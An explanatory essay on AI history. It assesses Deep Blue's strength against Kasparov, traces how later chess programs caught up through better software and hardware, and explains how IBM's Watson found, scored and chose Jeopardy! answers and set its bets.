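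The calculation assumes that each game was independent, with fixed odds, which makes the match look like a more reliable measurement than it was. Kasparov was visibly demoralised by the fourth game, and he wrote that game 2 had damaged his concentration for the rest of the match. If he had kept playing in game 2 and found the draw, and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

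### Who played the better chess?

Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to take his opportunities, and they did not accept that the best computer was now better than the best human. They also pointed out that IBM had paid for its match with the champion instead of qualifying by beating other top players, so nobody knew how Deep Blue would do against someone with a different style, such as the former champion Anatoly Karpov. They still admired the machine, which made fewer and less serious errors than it had in 1996.

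Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, had the chess program Fritz analyze Deep Blue's 1997 games while he was preparing for a match against Fritz. The program ran on a notebook computer with a 600 MHz processor. In ChessBase's *Vladimir Kramnik on Man vs Machine and world championships* (2002), he said that Fritz suggested better moves in almost every position and was "clearly stronger than Deep Blue, whatever the hardware".

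Kasparov replied within days, in ChessBase's *Garry Kasparov begs to differ* (2002). He called the comparison unverifiable because Deep Blue no longer existed, and said it had played close to perfectly in some games, especially games 2 to 5. He also argued that a machine built in secret by IBM's specialists must be better than a program anyone could buy. This last argument is weak, because a machine's price and secrecy are not evidence of how well it plays.

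Kramnik and Kasparov both had an interest in how strong people thought Deep Blue was. Kramnik was about to play Fritz for a large prize, and a win would look better if Fritz was stronger than Deep Blue. ChessBase, which published the interview, sold Fritz. Kasparov had lost to both Deep Blue and Kramnik, and his loss to Deep Blue looked better if the machine had been exceptional.

Kramnik at least had a method, but his account of the results changed. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, 16 years later, he wrote that Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten in positions needing deep calculation, and that Fritz's choices were usually slightly better in positional decisions. This is much milder than finding improvements in almost every position. It also fits Deep Blue's design, since calculation was its strength. Even the milder version depends on Kramnik's judgment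 of which moves were better, although few people were better qualified to judge. He remained convinced that Kasparov had been much stronger than Deep Blue and had lost his nerve.

A modern engine can judge the games instead of a human. In 2012 a computer-chess forum member using the name JBNielsen tried this in *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*. He ran all 12 games from the two matches through the engine Rybka 4, at 30 seconds a move, and turned the quality of each side's moves into a rating. Deep Blue came out ahead in both matches. Its rating for 1996 was 2713 to Kasparov's 2661, although Kasparov won that match 4–2.

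JBNielsen warned readers not to take the experiment too seriously. One good reason for caution is that an engine may prefer another engine's moves to a human's, though he doubted that this mattered much, because modern engines are strong enough to find the correct evaluation. He explained how the loser of a match could have the higher rating by comparing it to tennis, where a player can win three sets out of five while winning fewer games than the opponent. In 1996, for example, Kasparov played many bad moves in the game he lost, which lowered his average but lost him only one point.

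Averaging errors over a handful of games also ignores how hard the positions were. *CSE702 Week 9+*, a set of University at Buffalo course notes, describes a method that avoids this by judging every player on the same positions. It finds the simulated player whose choices best fit the real player's, measures how large the simulated player's errors would be on a fixed set of 150 reference games, and converts the result to a rating. The fit still depends on the games available, though, and six games per match would leave wide uncertainty.

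The best estimate is that Deep Blue was about as strong as Kasparov, and it may have been weaker. Strong players who studied the games mostly thought Kasparov was better, the one engine analysis favoured the machine, and the score is too close to settle the question. The conditions also helped Deep Blue, because Kasparov had seen none of the new machine's games, whereas IBM's grandmasters could study his whole career. Kasparov asked for a ten-game rematch, which IBM refused. He might have found the machine's weaknesses in that match, as he had in 1996, although the team could also have adjusted it between games.

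## How long did other chess programs take to match Deep Blue?

Other programs took nine and a half years to match Deep Blue's win against a world champion, or five and a half if a drawn match counts as equal. No program could play Deep Blue itself, because IBM ended the project within five months of the rematch.

### IBM withdraws, and Hsu tries to continue

Kasparov asked for a third match in an essay for Time magazine. According to Deseret News' *IBM team won't commit to Kasparov rematch*, he wanted ten games over 20 days. Outlook India's *The Man Who Beat Kasparov* mentions two of his conditions, that he get the logs of ten games between Deep Blue and a neutral player or another computer, and that IBM not organise the match.

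On 23 September 1997, Reuters quoted an IBM spokeswoman as saying that the company's scientists wanted to move on to other challenges. *The Week in Chess* reported, in a passage reprinted in *Kasparov vs. IBM's Deep Blue*, that IBM had no plans to revive the Deep Blue project. Kasparov was furious, and Keene (1997), in *Blue funk*, quotes him comparing IBM to an investor who takes his profits and runs. Newborn (2011), in *Beyond Deep Blue*, a history of the chess engines that followed, thinks IBM must have expected to win a third match but saw little to gain, since beating Kasparov again might have brought more bad publicity than good.

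Hsu still wanted to give Kasparov another match. He left IBM in October 1999 and spoke at Microsoft's research laboratory about a week later. Gasch (1999), who was in the audience, reported in *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft* that Hsu was seeking private backers for a chess card that would fit into a normal PC and play Kasparov for the world title. IBM had given him permission to build on the Deep Blue chip. He had previously thought a desktop machine might beat the champion as early as 2000, but was now aiming for 2001 or 2002 and gave himself a better than even chance. He had not yet started work on the card.

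By January 2000 Hsu had given up. *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000), a Malaysian chess column, summarises the open letter in which he explained why. Hsu had spent "a small personal fortune" on the rights to the chip, mainly to answer Kasparov's challenge. Kasparov's agent immediately ruled out playing for the title and, after a long exchange of emails, wrote that Kasparov did not want to be involved at all. The existing chip was not commercially viable, and Hsu could not find the energy to design a new one without a match to aim for. This is only Hsu's side, but Newborn confirms that neither the machine nor the match materialised.

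Hsu's plan therefore failed before anyone could test it. The engineering was probably feasible within a few years. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), he said that all of Deep Blue's core computation would by then fit on a single chip. He could imagine a plug-in card for a pocket computer that would "beat the pants off of Kasparov". But he was now working on mobile computing at Microsoft Research Asia, and other teams led computer chess.

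### Matches against top players, 2002 to 2006

Computers first became dangerous opponents at fast chess, because even the best grandmasters make simple mistakes when they have little time. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives the example of Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, who lost 4½–1½ to a PC program in blitz and other shortened games but beat it 1½–½ at tournament speed.

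In October 2002 Kramnik, the reigning world champion, played eight games at tournament speed in Bahrain against Deep Fritz, the version of Fritz for multiprocessor computers. According to Newborn's book, he led 3–1 after four games, lost the next two and drew the last two, so the match ended 4–4. Chabris (2002) wrote in the Wall Street Journal that Kramnik lost one game through a horrendous blunder and the other by resigning a position he could have drawn. Kasparov had probably also resigned a drawable position in game 2 against Deep Blue. After both the Bahrain match and the 1997 match, experts still considered the human the stronger player.

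Kasparov drew 3–3 with the program Deep Junior in New York in early 2003, when he was no longer champion but still had the highest rating in the world. FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003) describes each game. Kasparov won the first in 27 moves. In game 3 he ran short of time, missed a guaranteed draw and lost. In game 5 Deep Junior sacrificed a bishop on move 10 to expose Kasparov's king, and he repeated moves to draw rather than risk working out the attack at the board. He had a slight advantage in game 6 when he offered the draw that ended the match.

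Deep Junior's score against Kasparov was only half a point worse than Deep Blue's, a gap that luck could easily produce in six games. The later programs also faced harder conditions in at least one respect. ChessBase reported before the Bahrain match that Kramnik's terms gave him at least a month to practise against the final version of Deep Fritz, whereas Kasparov had seen none of the 1997 machine's games. A draw against an opponent who has studied the program for weeks is arguably as good a result as a one-point win against one who has not.

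The first clearly one-sided result came in 2005, when Hydra beat the British grandmaster Michael Adams in London. Newborn calls it perhaps the first major match in which an engine took a top grandmaster "to the cleaners". But Adams was not a world champion, and because Hydra used special chess hardware, as Deep Blue did, the match does not show what a program on an ordinary computer could do.

Deep Fritz finally beat a reigning world champion in 2006, defeating Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in a match in Bonn that ended on 5 December (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). Kramnik again had generous conditions. According to *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* (Friedel, 2022), he received the program many months in advance and could see its screen during the games while it was playing moves from its opening book. Before the match, he put his chances at 40 to 50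 percent.

In game 2 he had the better position for much of the game, but on move 34 he overlooked a checkmate in one move. Deep Fritz had calculated a forced draw, and when it displayed the mate, its operator thought he had entered the moves incorrectly. If that game had been a draw and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have finished 3½–2½, the same score as Deep Blue's win over Kasparov.

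| Criterion | Date | Program and hardware | Time after Deep Blue's win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better moves than Deep Blue, in Kramnik's judgment | April 2002 | Fritz on a notebook computer | 4 years 11 months |
| Draw with the reigning champion | October 2002 | Deep Fritz on an eight-processor computer | 5 years 5 months |
| Draw with Kasparov | February 2003 | Deep Junior | 5 years 9 months |
| One-sided win over a top grandmaster | 2005 | Hydra on special hardware | about 8 years |
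| Rating above any human's | 2006 | Rybka 1.2 on a standard PC | about 9 years |
| Win over the reigning champion | December 2006 | Deep Fritz on a server | 9 years 7 months |

Five to six years is probably the better estimate of how long other programs took to play as well as Deep Blue. The 2006 win is the closest equivalent of IBM's result, but the match couldn't take place until Kramnik, who played title matches in 2004 and 2006, was available and a sponsor was willing to put up a million dollars. The rating in the table comes from AI Impacts' comparison of the Swedish association's list with FIDE's.

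### Several teams caught up together

Deep Fritz drew with a champion only four months before Deep Junior did, so the estimate of how long other programs took to match Deep Blue would hardly change if Deep Fritz had never existed.

Programs of similar strength also kept taking the lead from each other. According to Newborn, the World Computer Chess Championships from 2002 to 2006 went to Deep Junior, Shredder, Deep Junior again, Zappa and Junior. Fritz won none of them. Hydra beat Shredder 5½–2½ in a 2004 match, and Junior beat Fritz 4–2 in 2007, the year after Fritz beat Kramnik.

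Fritz was not the strongest program when it beat the champion. *Rybka's immortal game*, which Doggers wrote about a week after the Bonn match, gives a rating list from the magazine Computer Schach und Spiele for programs running on a single processor. Rybka led with 2972 points, and Fritz 10 was fifth with 2832. The programs from second to seventh place were within 43 points of each other, so the second-placed program's expected score against the seventh was only about 56 percent.

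Jeroen Noomen, who prepared Rybka's openings, had run about 650 test games between Rybka and Fritz 10. Rybka scored 65 percent, equivalent to a lead of about 108 points. Noomen had an interest in the result, but the magazine's list showed an even larger gap, 140 points. He expected a similar gap between the multiprocessor versions, and said the best program had never been so far ahead of the second best. That may have been true of programs on the rating lists, but Deep Blue's lead over PC programs in 1997 was probably larger.

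Matthias Wüllenweber, speaking for Fritz's developers, told journalists that they had stayed out of that year's computer competitions because preparing for Kramnik was a different job. A human might lock up the pawns and leave a program with no long forcing lines to calculate, which was not a problem against other computers. So the best program for playing Kramnik might not be the best at beating other programs. Still, Rybka's lead was large enough that it would probably have done at least as well as Fritz in Bonn.

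### Less speed and better software

None of the PC programs came close to Deep Blue's speed. According to ChessBase, Fritz searched 170,000 positions a second on a 150 MHz Pentium in 1996. For the 2002 match, ChessBase expected Deep Fritz to search about 3 million a second on eight processors, and Friedel reports 9.462 million for the 2006 machine. Deep Blue averaged 126 million a second in long searches, about 42 times the speed expected in 2002 and 13 times the 2006 speed.

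If speed were all that mattered, the 2002 Deep Fritz would have been much weaker than Deep Blue. Newborn uses a rule of thumb that doubling a program's speed adds about 100 rating points. Deep Blue's 42-fold speed advantage is about 5.4 doublings, which would put Deep Fritz 540 points behind. The rule that Hsu's team used in 1995 (200 points for every sixfold increase in speed) gives a gap of about 420 points. A player that far below Deep Blue would have needed extraordinary luck to draw a match with Kramnik.

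These rules probably exaggerate the value of speed for very fast machines. In a test of Houdini 3, an engine from the early 2010s, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions a move added about 300 points, but doubling it from 2 million to 4 million added only 79. Deep Blue searched more than 20 billion positions in a three-minute move. If its returns diminished in the same way, much of its extra speed added little to its strength.

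The rest of the difference came from software, which had become much more selective in its search. In game 2 in Bonn, for example, just before Kramnik's blunder, Deep Fritz had searched 18 plies deep in 28 seconds, and much deeper on selected lines. At 9.462 million positions a second, it had examined about 265 million positions. Deep Blue examined about 85 times as many in a typical three-minute search but reached about 12 plies.

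The two depths are not directly comparable. Deep Fritz was recapturing a piece in a simplified position, which is easier to search than a full board, and a depth of 18 plies does not mean that it examined every line that far. As Hsu said in 2005, commercial programs also pruned heavily, and the match results suggest that the pruning was worth the risk.

Evaluation had improved too. Hsu recalled that after the rematch, an international master tried the position after Deep Blue's knight sacrifice in game 6 against the commercial programs of the time. They all lost because they won back a pawn instead of continuing to attack the king. Deep Blue's values for king safety were high enough to make it continue the attack.

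Vasik Rajlich, Rybka's programmer, gave Doggers an example of how programs' evaluations differed by 2006. In an endgame where White had an extra pawn but only modest winning chances, the 1997 program Fritz 5.32 put White's advantage at a full pawn. Fritz 9 put it at 0.86 and Rybka 1.2 at 0.57, which Doggers considered about right. Rajlich's own earlier version, Rybka 1.0, did worst, at 1.30. One position chosen by a competitor proves little, but the example shows the kind of error that programmers were finding and correcting.

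Commercial developers had an advantage in this work because thousands of people used their programs. Newborn thinks these users' feedback was far more effective than the testing the IBM team could do. Deep Blue also had more bugs than its commercial rivals.

In 2005, Hsu doubted that a machine needed all of Deep Blue's knowledge to beat Kasparov. He had watched Kasparov and Kramnik struggle against PC programs that had less knowledge but searched deeply. Rajlich instead credited Rybka's strength mainly to its evaluation. Both could be right, because they were talking about different opponents. Deep search with moderate knowledge may have been enough to challenge a champion, while a program may have needed better evaluation to beat other programs that also searched deeply.

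PCs took much longer to match Deep Blue's speed than its playing strength. A good consumer processor from 2021 could run the engine Stockfish at about 78 million positions a second, still below Deep Blue's average 24 years earlier. Positions per second is only a rough comparison between different programs, but anyone who assumed PCs would need Deep Blue's speed to match its play would have predicted the match more than 15 years too late.

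### Running new programs on old computers

Testing a modern program at the speed of an old computer helps separate the effects of software and hardware. Hippke did this with Stockfish 8, an engine released in 2016, by limiting how many positions it could search. Hippke then estimated a rating for each speed from games the slowed versions played against each other and some older engines. At the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a good PC processor in 1997, Stockfish 8 had an estimated rating of about 3000. It reached Kasparov's level at the speed of a 100 MHz 486, which was already on sale in 1994.

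If these estimates are right, a home computer with algorithms that nobody had yet invented could have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. IBM's special hardware would then have made up for the lack of those algorithms.

But the experiment did not use a real 486. Hippke converted positions per second into processor models and dates, with an error of up to two years, and gave the slowed program a gigabyte of memory, which almost no 486 had. The ratings also come from games between engines, not against people.

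We also can't tell from the experiment when PC programs passed Deep Blue. Hippke somewhat arbitrarily rated Deep Blue at 2900 on the chart because it had narrowly beaten Kasparov, and the point where PC programs pass it depends on that assumed rating. The comparison with Kasparov is more reliable because he had an actual rating.

Hippke then tried the reverse in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, running old programs on modern computers. Fritz from 1997 would have been the ideal choice, but it could not connect to modern testing software. Rebel 6, another 1990s engine, could connect, but it lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish, so the results could not be used to measure how far behind it was.

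Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one. Stockfish 13 was 379 points stronger on a rating list with many different engines, and 631 points stronger in Stockfish's tests against its own older versions. Good consumer processors became about eight times faster between those years, and giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing closed 189 points of the gap. Hippke concluded that compute explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress and better algorithms explained the rest.

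That calculation doesn't quite give each factor's share of the total, because Stockfish 13 was still 32 times as efficient when both versions ran at the same speed, and the faster hardware multiplied that gain. Counting in doublings avoids the problem. The factor of 32 from software is five doublings and the factor of eight from hardware is three, so hardware supplied three of the eight doublings, or 38 percent, which is within Hippke's range.

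The games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that longer ones would give similar results. The period is also wrong for judging how rivals caught up with Deep Blue, because Stockfish had added a neural network to its evaluation by version 13, an improvement that programmers in 2002 did not have. The share due to software in the years after 1997 could have been higher or lower than 62 percent, but Deep Fritz's speeds are more direct evidence that it was large.

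### Was Deep Blue a jump?

Deep Blue could have been a sudden leap ahead of the trend or one more step in steady progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for leaps in the year-end rating of the best program on the Swedish association's list from 1984 to 2018. It measured each rise in years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest rise, in 2008, was worth four years.

The Swedish association's list can't settle how long other programs took to match Deep Blue, because Deep Blue was never on it. The association plays programs against each other on standard computers, and Deep Blue couldn't be installed on one. The list does show that PC programs improved steadily both before and after 1997, regardless of IBM's work.

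Even for PC programs, rating gains on the list can reflect better hardware as well as better software, since the association sometimes upgrades its standard computer. It did so in 2008, at about the same time as Rybka 3 took first place, and the average rating of the programs on the list rose by 120 points. AI Impacts attributes the rise partly to the new computers and partly to better software.

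By a rough calculation, Deep Blue's lead over PC programs in 1997 was worth about four to nine years of progress. This assumes an estimated lead of 200 to 400 points and gains of 45 points a year. AI Impacts' other chess page lists machine ratings of about 800 in 1957, 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in 2020. These imply gains of about 43 points a year before 2006 and 47 after, although the source for the 1957 figure is weak. Deep Blue's lead would then be at least as large as the 2008 jump but below the ten-year threshold. Only the 510 points from Hsu's test games, which probably overstate the lead, would put it above ten years.

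The same calculation predicts that PC programs would catch up between about 2001 and 2006. The drawn matches of 2002 and 2003 and the win in 2006 fall within this range, though it is so wide that they were likely to fall in or near it.

Deep Blue was a smaller advance over IBM's own earlier machines. Deep Thought 2 was about 200 rating points below Kasparov by 1995, and Deep Blue was roughly his equal two years later. At the usual rate of progress, the gain would have been 90 points, so the extra 110 represent about two and a half years of progress. IBM's machines had been ahead of most rivals for years, so much of the lead in 1997 came from earlier gains that the Swedish list also left out.

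## How did Watson answer Jeopardy! clues?

Watson searched a large store of text for hundreds of possible answers to a clue. Dozens of separate programs, none of them reliable alone, scored the evidence for each answer. Watson then combined the scores into an estimate of how likely its best answer was to be right, and used that estimate to decide whether to answer.

### What the game demands

A *Jeopardy!* board has 30 clues in six categories, each with a dollar value. A player picks a clue, the host reads it aloud, and the first player to press the buzzer afterwards answers. A right answer earns the clue's value, while a wrong one loses it and lets the opponents try. The host took about three seconds on average to read a clue, and by the end of that time Watson needed an answer and a good estimate of how likely it was to be right.

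The clues are often indirect. In one that Ferrucci cites, a man told reporters after the discovery of George Mallory's body that he still thought he had been first. The answer is Edmund Hillary, but the clue never mentions Mount Everest, which connects the two climbers. Other clues are word puzzles. In a category called Rhyme Time, the place where Pelé keeps his ball is a "soccer locker". Puzzles make up only 2 to 3 percent of clues, but they usually fill a whole category, so failing at them can lose a game. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that use pictures or sound, or that the host has to explain.

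The subjects of Jeopardy! clues vary too widely for anyone to prepare a database of answers. Ferrucci and colleagues went through 20,000 past clues looking for the word that indicates the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling in chess. They found 2,500 different types, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. About 12 percent of the clues had no such word. Watson could answer fewer than 2 percent of clues simply by looking up the answer in an existing database.

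Watson relied mainly on text for the rest. It had no internet connection during a game, so the team stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works beforehand. Software then expanded the collection by finding related web pages, cutting them into short passages and keeping the informative ones. The final collection had 6.8 million documents and filled 50 gigabytes, according to Epstein, Schor and colleagues in *Making Watson fast*.

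### From a clue to a list of candidates

Ferrucci and colleagues use the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" to show how scoring works. The answer is Richard Nixon.

In the first stage, *question analysis*, Watson parsed the clue's grammar and picked out names, dates and relations. It also checked whether the clue was a puzzle or needed splitting into parts. It then identified the *focus*, the part of the clue that the answer would replace. In the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", the focus is "He", which is also the only hint about the type of answer. Replacing the focus with a candidate answer, such as "Nixon", turned the clue into a statement that Watson could compare with its stored text.

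Watson next sent queries based on the clue to several text search engines and databases. The team designed this *primary search* to miss as little as possible, even if most of what it found was useless, because no later stage could recover an answer it missed. They tuned it until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues, which limited the accuracy of the later stages to about 85 percent.

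The software then took candidate answers from the search results, using the titles of encyclopedia articles that matched the clue and the names in matching passages. For example, the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974" would produce both Ford and Nixon. A typical clue produced several hundred candidates.

Examining every candidate answer closely would have taken too long, so a *soft filter* applied quick tests, such as how likely a candidate was to be the right type of thing. Around 100 candidates passed in the 2010 version. The others went straight to the final ranking with only the scores they already had.

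For each candidate that passed, Watson searched its text again, requiring the candidate's name to appear along with words from the clue. Requiring "Nixon" would bring up passages that mentioned both Nixon and the pardon. This second search could find support for a candidate that had first turned up in an unhelpful document.

### Scoring the evidence

Watson had more than 50 scoring programs, and Ferrucci and colleagues describe how three of them compared the pardon clue with the passage about Ford and Nixon. One counted the words that the clue and the passage shared, giving more weight to rare words. Another measured the longest similar sequence of words, such as the date. Both programs gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same scores because the two names appeared in the same sentence. The third program compared grammatical structure. The correct answer to the clue was the person who received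 a pardon, and in the passage Nixon received it from Ford, so this program gave Nixon a higher score.

Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. Thoreau was born in 1817, so the date check ruled him out. Another clue was about the country with the longest land border with Chile. A simple text search favoured Bolivia, because news articles often mentioned its border dispute with Chile. Watson correctly chose Argentina, which had stronger support from geographical data, matching passages and reliable sources.

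The scoring programs could also be wrong. One clue asked for the liquid that cushions a cell's nucleus, which is cytoplasm. In slides by Ferrucci and colleagues, cytoplasm at first scored only 0.2 as a type of liquid, while plasma scored 0.7. A stored passage described cytoplasm as a fluid, but Watson still needed evidence that a fluid could count as a liquid. It had learned this from a large amount of text, and the added evidence raised cytoplasm's score.

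### Merging the answers and estimating confidence

Watson merged candidate answers that seemed to mean the same thing, such as "Nixon", "Richard Nixon" and "President Nixon", and combined their scores, since each could have part of the evidence. It also had to choose which name to keep, and a bad choice could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Gondek, Lally and colleagues, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, give the example of wrongly merging "J.F.K." with the airport named after him. Watson reduced this risk by ranking the candidates before merging them and usually keeping the higher-ranked name.

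In one practice game, Watson merged "sword" with "Excalibur" and answered "sword". The host asked for something more specific. Watson had recorded that Excalibur was the more specific of the two, so it could give the right answer.

Watson then turned each candidate's scores into a confidence with a logistic function. If the candidate's scores are x₁ to x_M, the confidence is

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_M x_M)))

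Each score has a weight β, and β₀ is a constant. The weighted sum can be any number, and the function converts it into a number between 0 and 1. In *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, Murdock and Tesauro interpret this number as the probability that the answer is correct.

The weights came from about 25,000 past clues with known answers. Running Watson on these clues gave 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate answer, each with 550 scores. That is about 230 candidates per clue, nearly all of them wrong. A fairly simple method called logistic regression then found the weights that best separated the right candidates from the wrong ones. Gondek and colleagues also tried neural networks, decision trees and several other methods, but logistic regression consistently worked better.

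A small invented example shows the calculation. Suppose there are only three scores and the constant is −3.

| Score | Weight | Nixon | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Longest similar sequence | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Grammatical match | 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Nixon's sum is −3 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 3.6 = 2.0, which gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88. Ford's sum is −3 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.8 = −0.8, which gives a confidence of 0.31. If the threshold for buzzing is 0.5, Watson buzzes and answers "Nixon". The two confidences add up to more than 1 because the formula treats each candidate separately.

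If the grammar program handles the passage badly and gives Nixon only 0.3, Nixon's sum falls to −0.4 and its confidence to 0.40. Nixon is still the best candidate answer, but Watson doesn't buzz in.

Watson ranked its candidate answers in seven phases. It kept the best 100 after the first phase and only five after a later one, because the evidence that separates good candidates from bad ones is not always the best evidence for choosing among the top few. Watson also used separate weights for some kinds of clue, such as puzzles and questions about dates. Many scoring programs gave no result for a given clue (a date check needs a date in the clue), so the system recorded which scores were missing and used that as evidence.

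These refinements raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over a single phase of logistic regression, and raised precision by 5.9 points when Watson attempted 70 percent of the clues. The gains were useful, but most of Watson's performance evidently came from good evidence and a fairly simple way of weighing it.

### When to buzz

For most of a game, Watson buzzed if its confidence was above about 50 percent. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) explains this threshold. At 50 percent confidence, a player who answers a $1,000 clue is as likely to lose $1,000 as to gain it, so the expected change in score is zero. Staying silent also leaves the player's score unchanged, but it gives the opponents a chance to answer.

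By this argument, the threshold should be slightly below 50 percent. In simulations of average human contestants early in a game, the best threshold for a $1,000 clue was about 44 percent. Tesauro and colleagues still thought 50 percent was a sensible choice for Watson, because its confidence estimates were slightly too high in that range and its wrong answers often revealed the right one to its opponents.

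The threshold could move much further near the end of a game. In the last round, Final Jeopardy, players can at most double their scores, so a leader with more than twice the second player's score is sure to win. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800, with one $800 clue left before Final Jeopardy. The best threshold was zero, because Watson had nothing to lose by guessing. A right answer would win the game, and a wrong one would leave Watson with $27,200, still more than twice $13,500. The second player would then need to answer the clue correctly to have a chance, which was also true if Watson stayed silent.

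Watson was also fast on the buzzer. The team estimated that when two top champions were also trying to buzz, Watson would buzz first about 70 percent of the time. Three equally fast players would each be first a third of the time.

### Choosing clues and placing bets

Each game has three hidden Daily Doubles, one in the first round and two in the second. Only the player who selects one can answer it, and they can bet up to their whole score. Finding one first is therefore valuable, partly because it keeps the opponents from using it.

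Watson looked for Daily Doubles using probabilities calculated from about 3,000 past episodes. Daily Doubles are usually in the lower three rows and are more common in some columns than others. Whenever a square turned out to be an ordinary clue, Watson updated the probabilities for the rest of the board. If the round has only one Daily Double, the probability of every other square is divided by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the square just ruled out. For example, ruling out a square with a 10 percent chance would raise another from 8 percent to 8/0.9, or about 8.9 percent.

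Watson picked the square most likely to hide a Daily Double, with a small adjustment for its chance of keeping control of the board. Once the players had found all the Daily Doubles in a round, it chose low-value clues in categories where it still had a lot to learn. Seeing the right answers helped it work out what kind of answer a category called for, and its accuracy rose by about 4 percent between the first and last clue in a category.

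Tesauro and colleagues tested these choices in simulated matches against models of the show's best players. When Watson took the clues from left to right and top to bottom, it found 32 percent of the Daily Doubles and won 62 percent of the matches. With its full method, it found 56 percent of them and won 71 percent of the matches.

Players bet on a Daily Double before they see the clue, so Watson could not use its evidence scores to decide how much to risk. It estimated its chance of being right, p, from how well it had done on earlier clues in the category. If S is its score and b is the bet, its chance of winning the game is

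E(b) = p × V(S + b) + (1 − p) × V(S − b)

V is the estimated chance of winning from the position after the bet. It came from a neural network trained on millions of simulated games.

In one practice game, Watson reached a Daily Double with $11,000, while its opponents had $4,200 each. It had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly, so its estimated chance of getting this one right was 75 percent, and the formula recommended a bet of about $9,300. At 45 percent it would have recommended the minimum, $5, and at 85 percent the whole $11,000. Watson bet $6,700 because the team had added limits on risk, and it got the clue right. The smaller bet reduced its estimated chance of winning the game only from 76.6 to 76.4 percent, and would have left it much better off after a wrong answer.

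Human contestants bet much less. On the last Daily Double of a game they risked $2,870 on average, while the best bet in the simulations was $6,220. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that this caution lowered the contestants' chance of winning by 3 to 4 percentage points.

For Final Jeopardy, Watson estimated its chance of being right from the category title, simulated thousands of possible bets by its opponents, and chose the bet that won most often. Near the end of a game, it also used simulations to choose its Daily Double bets, because the neural network sometimes made serious errors at that stage.

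Together, these strategies raised Watson's simulated win rate from 50 to 70 percent without making it any better at answering questions. The simulator appears to have been fairly accurate. It predicted beforehand that Watson would win 72 percent of its 55 practice games against former tournament finalists and semi-finalists, and Watson won 71 percent.

### Four years of development

At the end of 2006, Ferrucci's group estimated that building a machine good enough for the show would take three to five years. It took about four. Ferrucci recruited about a dozen scientists at first, and the team grew to 25.

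The IBM team began with PIQUANT, a question-answering system that four people at the company had worked on for six years and that ranked among the top three to five in the TREC competition. After spending four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!*, the team tested it on 500 past clues. It got 13 percent right when it had to answer every clue, and only 47 percent right on the 5 percent of clues where it was most confident. Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledge that more adaptation would have improved these figures, but months of further work on the old design failed to produce promising results, and the team adopted DeepQA in late 2007.

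| Date | Share of clues attempted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, December 2006 | 100% | 13% |
| September 2008 | 100% | above 50% |
| End of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| 2010 | 100% | slightly above 67% |

The rows for 70 percent attempted best show the progress under DeepQA. Precision rose by 15 points in less than two years, which halved the share of wrong answers. Improvement had slowed by 2010 because the remaining problems were either very hard or affected only a few clues.

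The 2010 figures also show how useful the confidence estimates were. Out of 100 clues, Watson answered 70 and got 85 percent of those right, or about 60. If it had answered all 100, it would have got about 67 right, so it would have been right on only seven or eight of the 30 clues it skipped, or about a quarter.

Some of Watson's early mistakes were ridiculous. One clue was about a 1918 New York Times headline that announced the "end of" something with an exclamation point. Watson answered "a sentence" instead of World War I. In response, the team improved how Watson used dates, among other changes.

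Watson's developers tested each idea by its effect on the whole system, because a program that worked well alone could add little when combined with the others. In three years they ran more than 5,500 experiments averaging 2,000 processor-hours each, a total of about 11 million processor-hours, or more than 1,200 years on a single processor.

### From two hours to three seconds

For about the first two years, the team worked on accuracy and mostly ignored speed. Watson took one to two hours to answer a question on a single processor core. This work was fairly easy to divide among many cores, more so than Deep Blue's search, because the cores could score passages and candidate answers independently.

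Epstein and colleagues spread Watson over about 70 IBM servers with 32 cores each, about 2,300 cores in total. The average time to answer a clue fell below three seconds, making the system roughly 1,200 to 2,400 times faster. Other IBM sources give totals of 2,500, 2,880 and about 3,000 cores, perhaps because they describe different versions or count different parts of the system.

Watson needed more than extra processors to answer quickly enough. Reading from disks was too slow, so the team kept all the data Watson needed in memory. Searching the whole text collection for passages could take 100 seconds on one processor, so they divided the collection into 79 parts and searched them at the same time. They also analysed the grammar of the stored text in advance, which took hundreds of processors many days. For very short clues, Watson could skip the second search for evidence and answer quickly.

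### What was general and what was specific to Jeopardy!

DeepQA's basic design could also work for questions outside *Jeopardy!*. It could still generate candidate answers, collect evidence and learn how to weigh it, and it could reuse many of its programs for analysing language, dates and places. In 2010 the team repeated their earlier test on TREC questions. DeepQA got 51 percent right before they adapted it and 67 percent afterwards, and the second score was nearly the same as on *Jeopardy!* clues.

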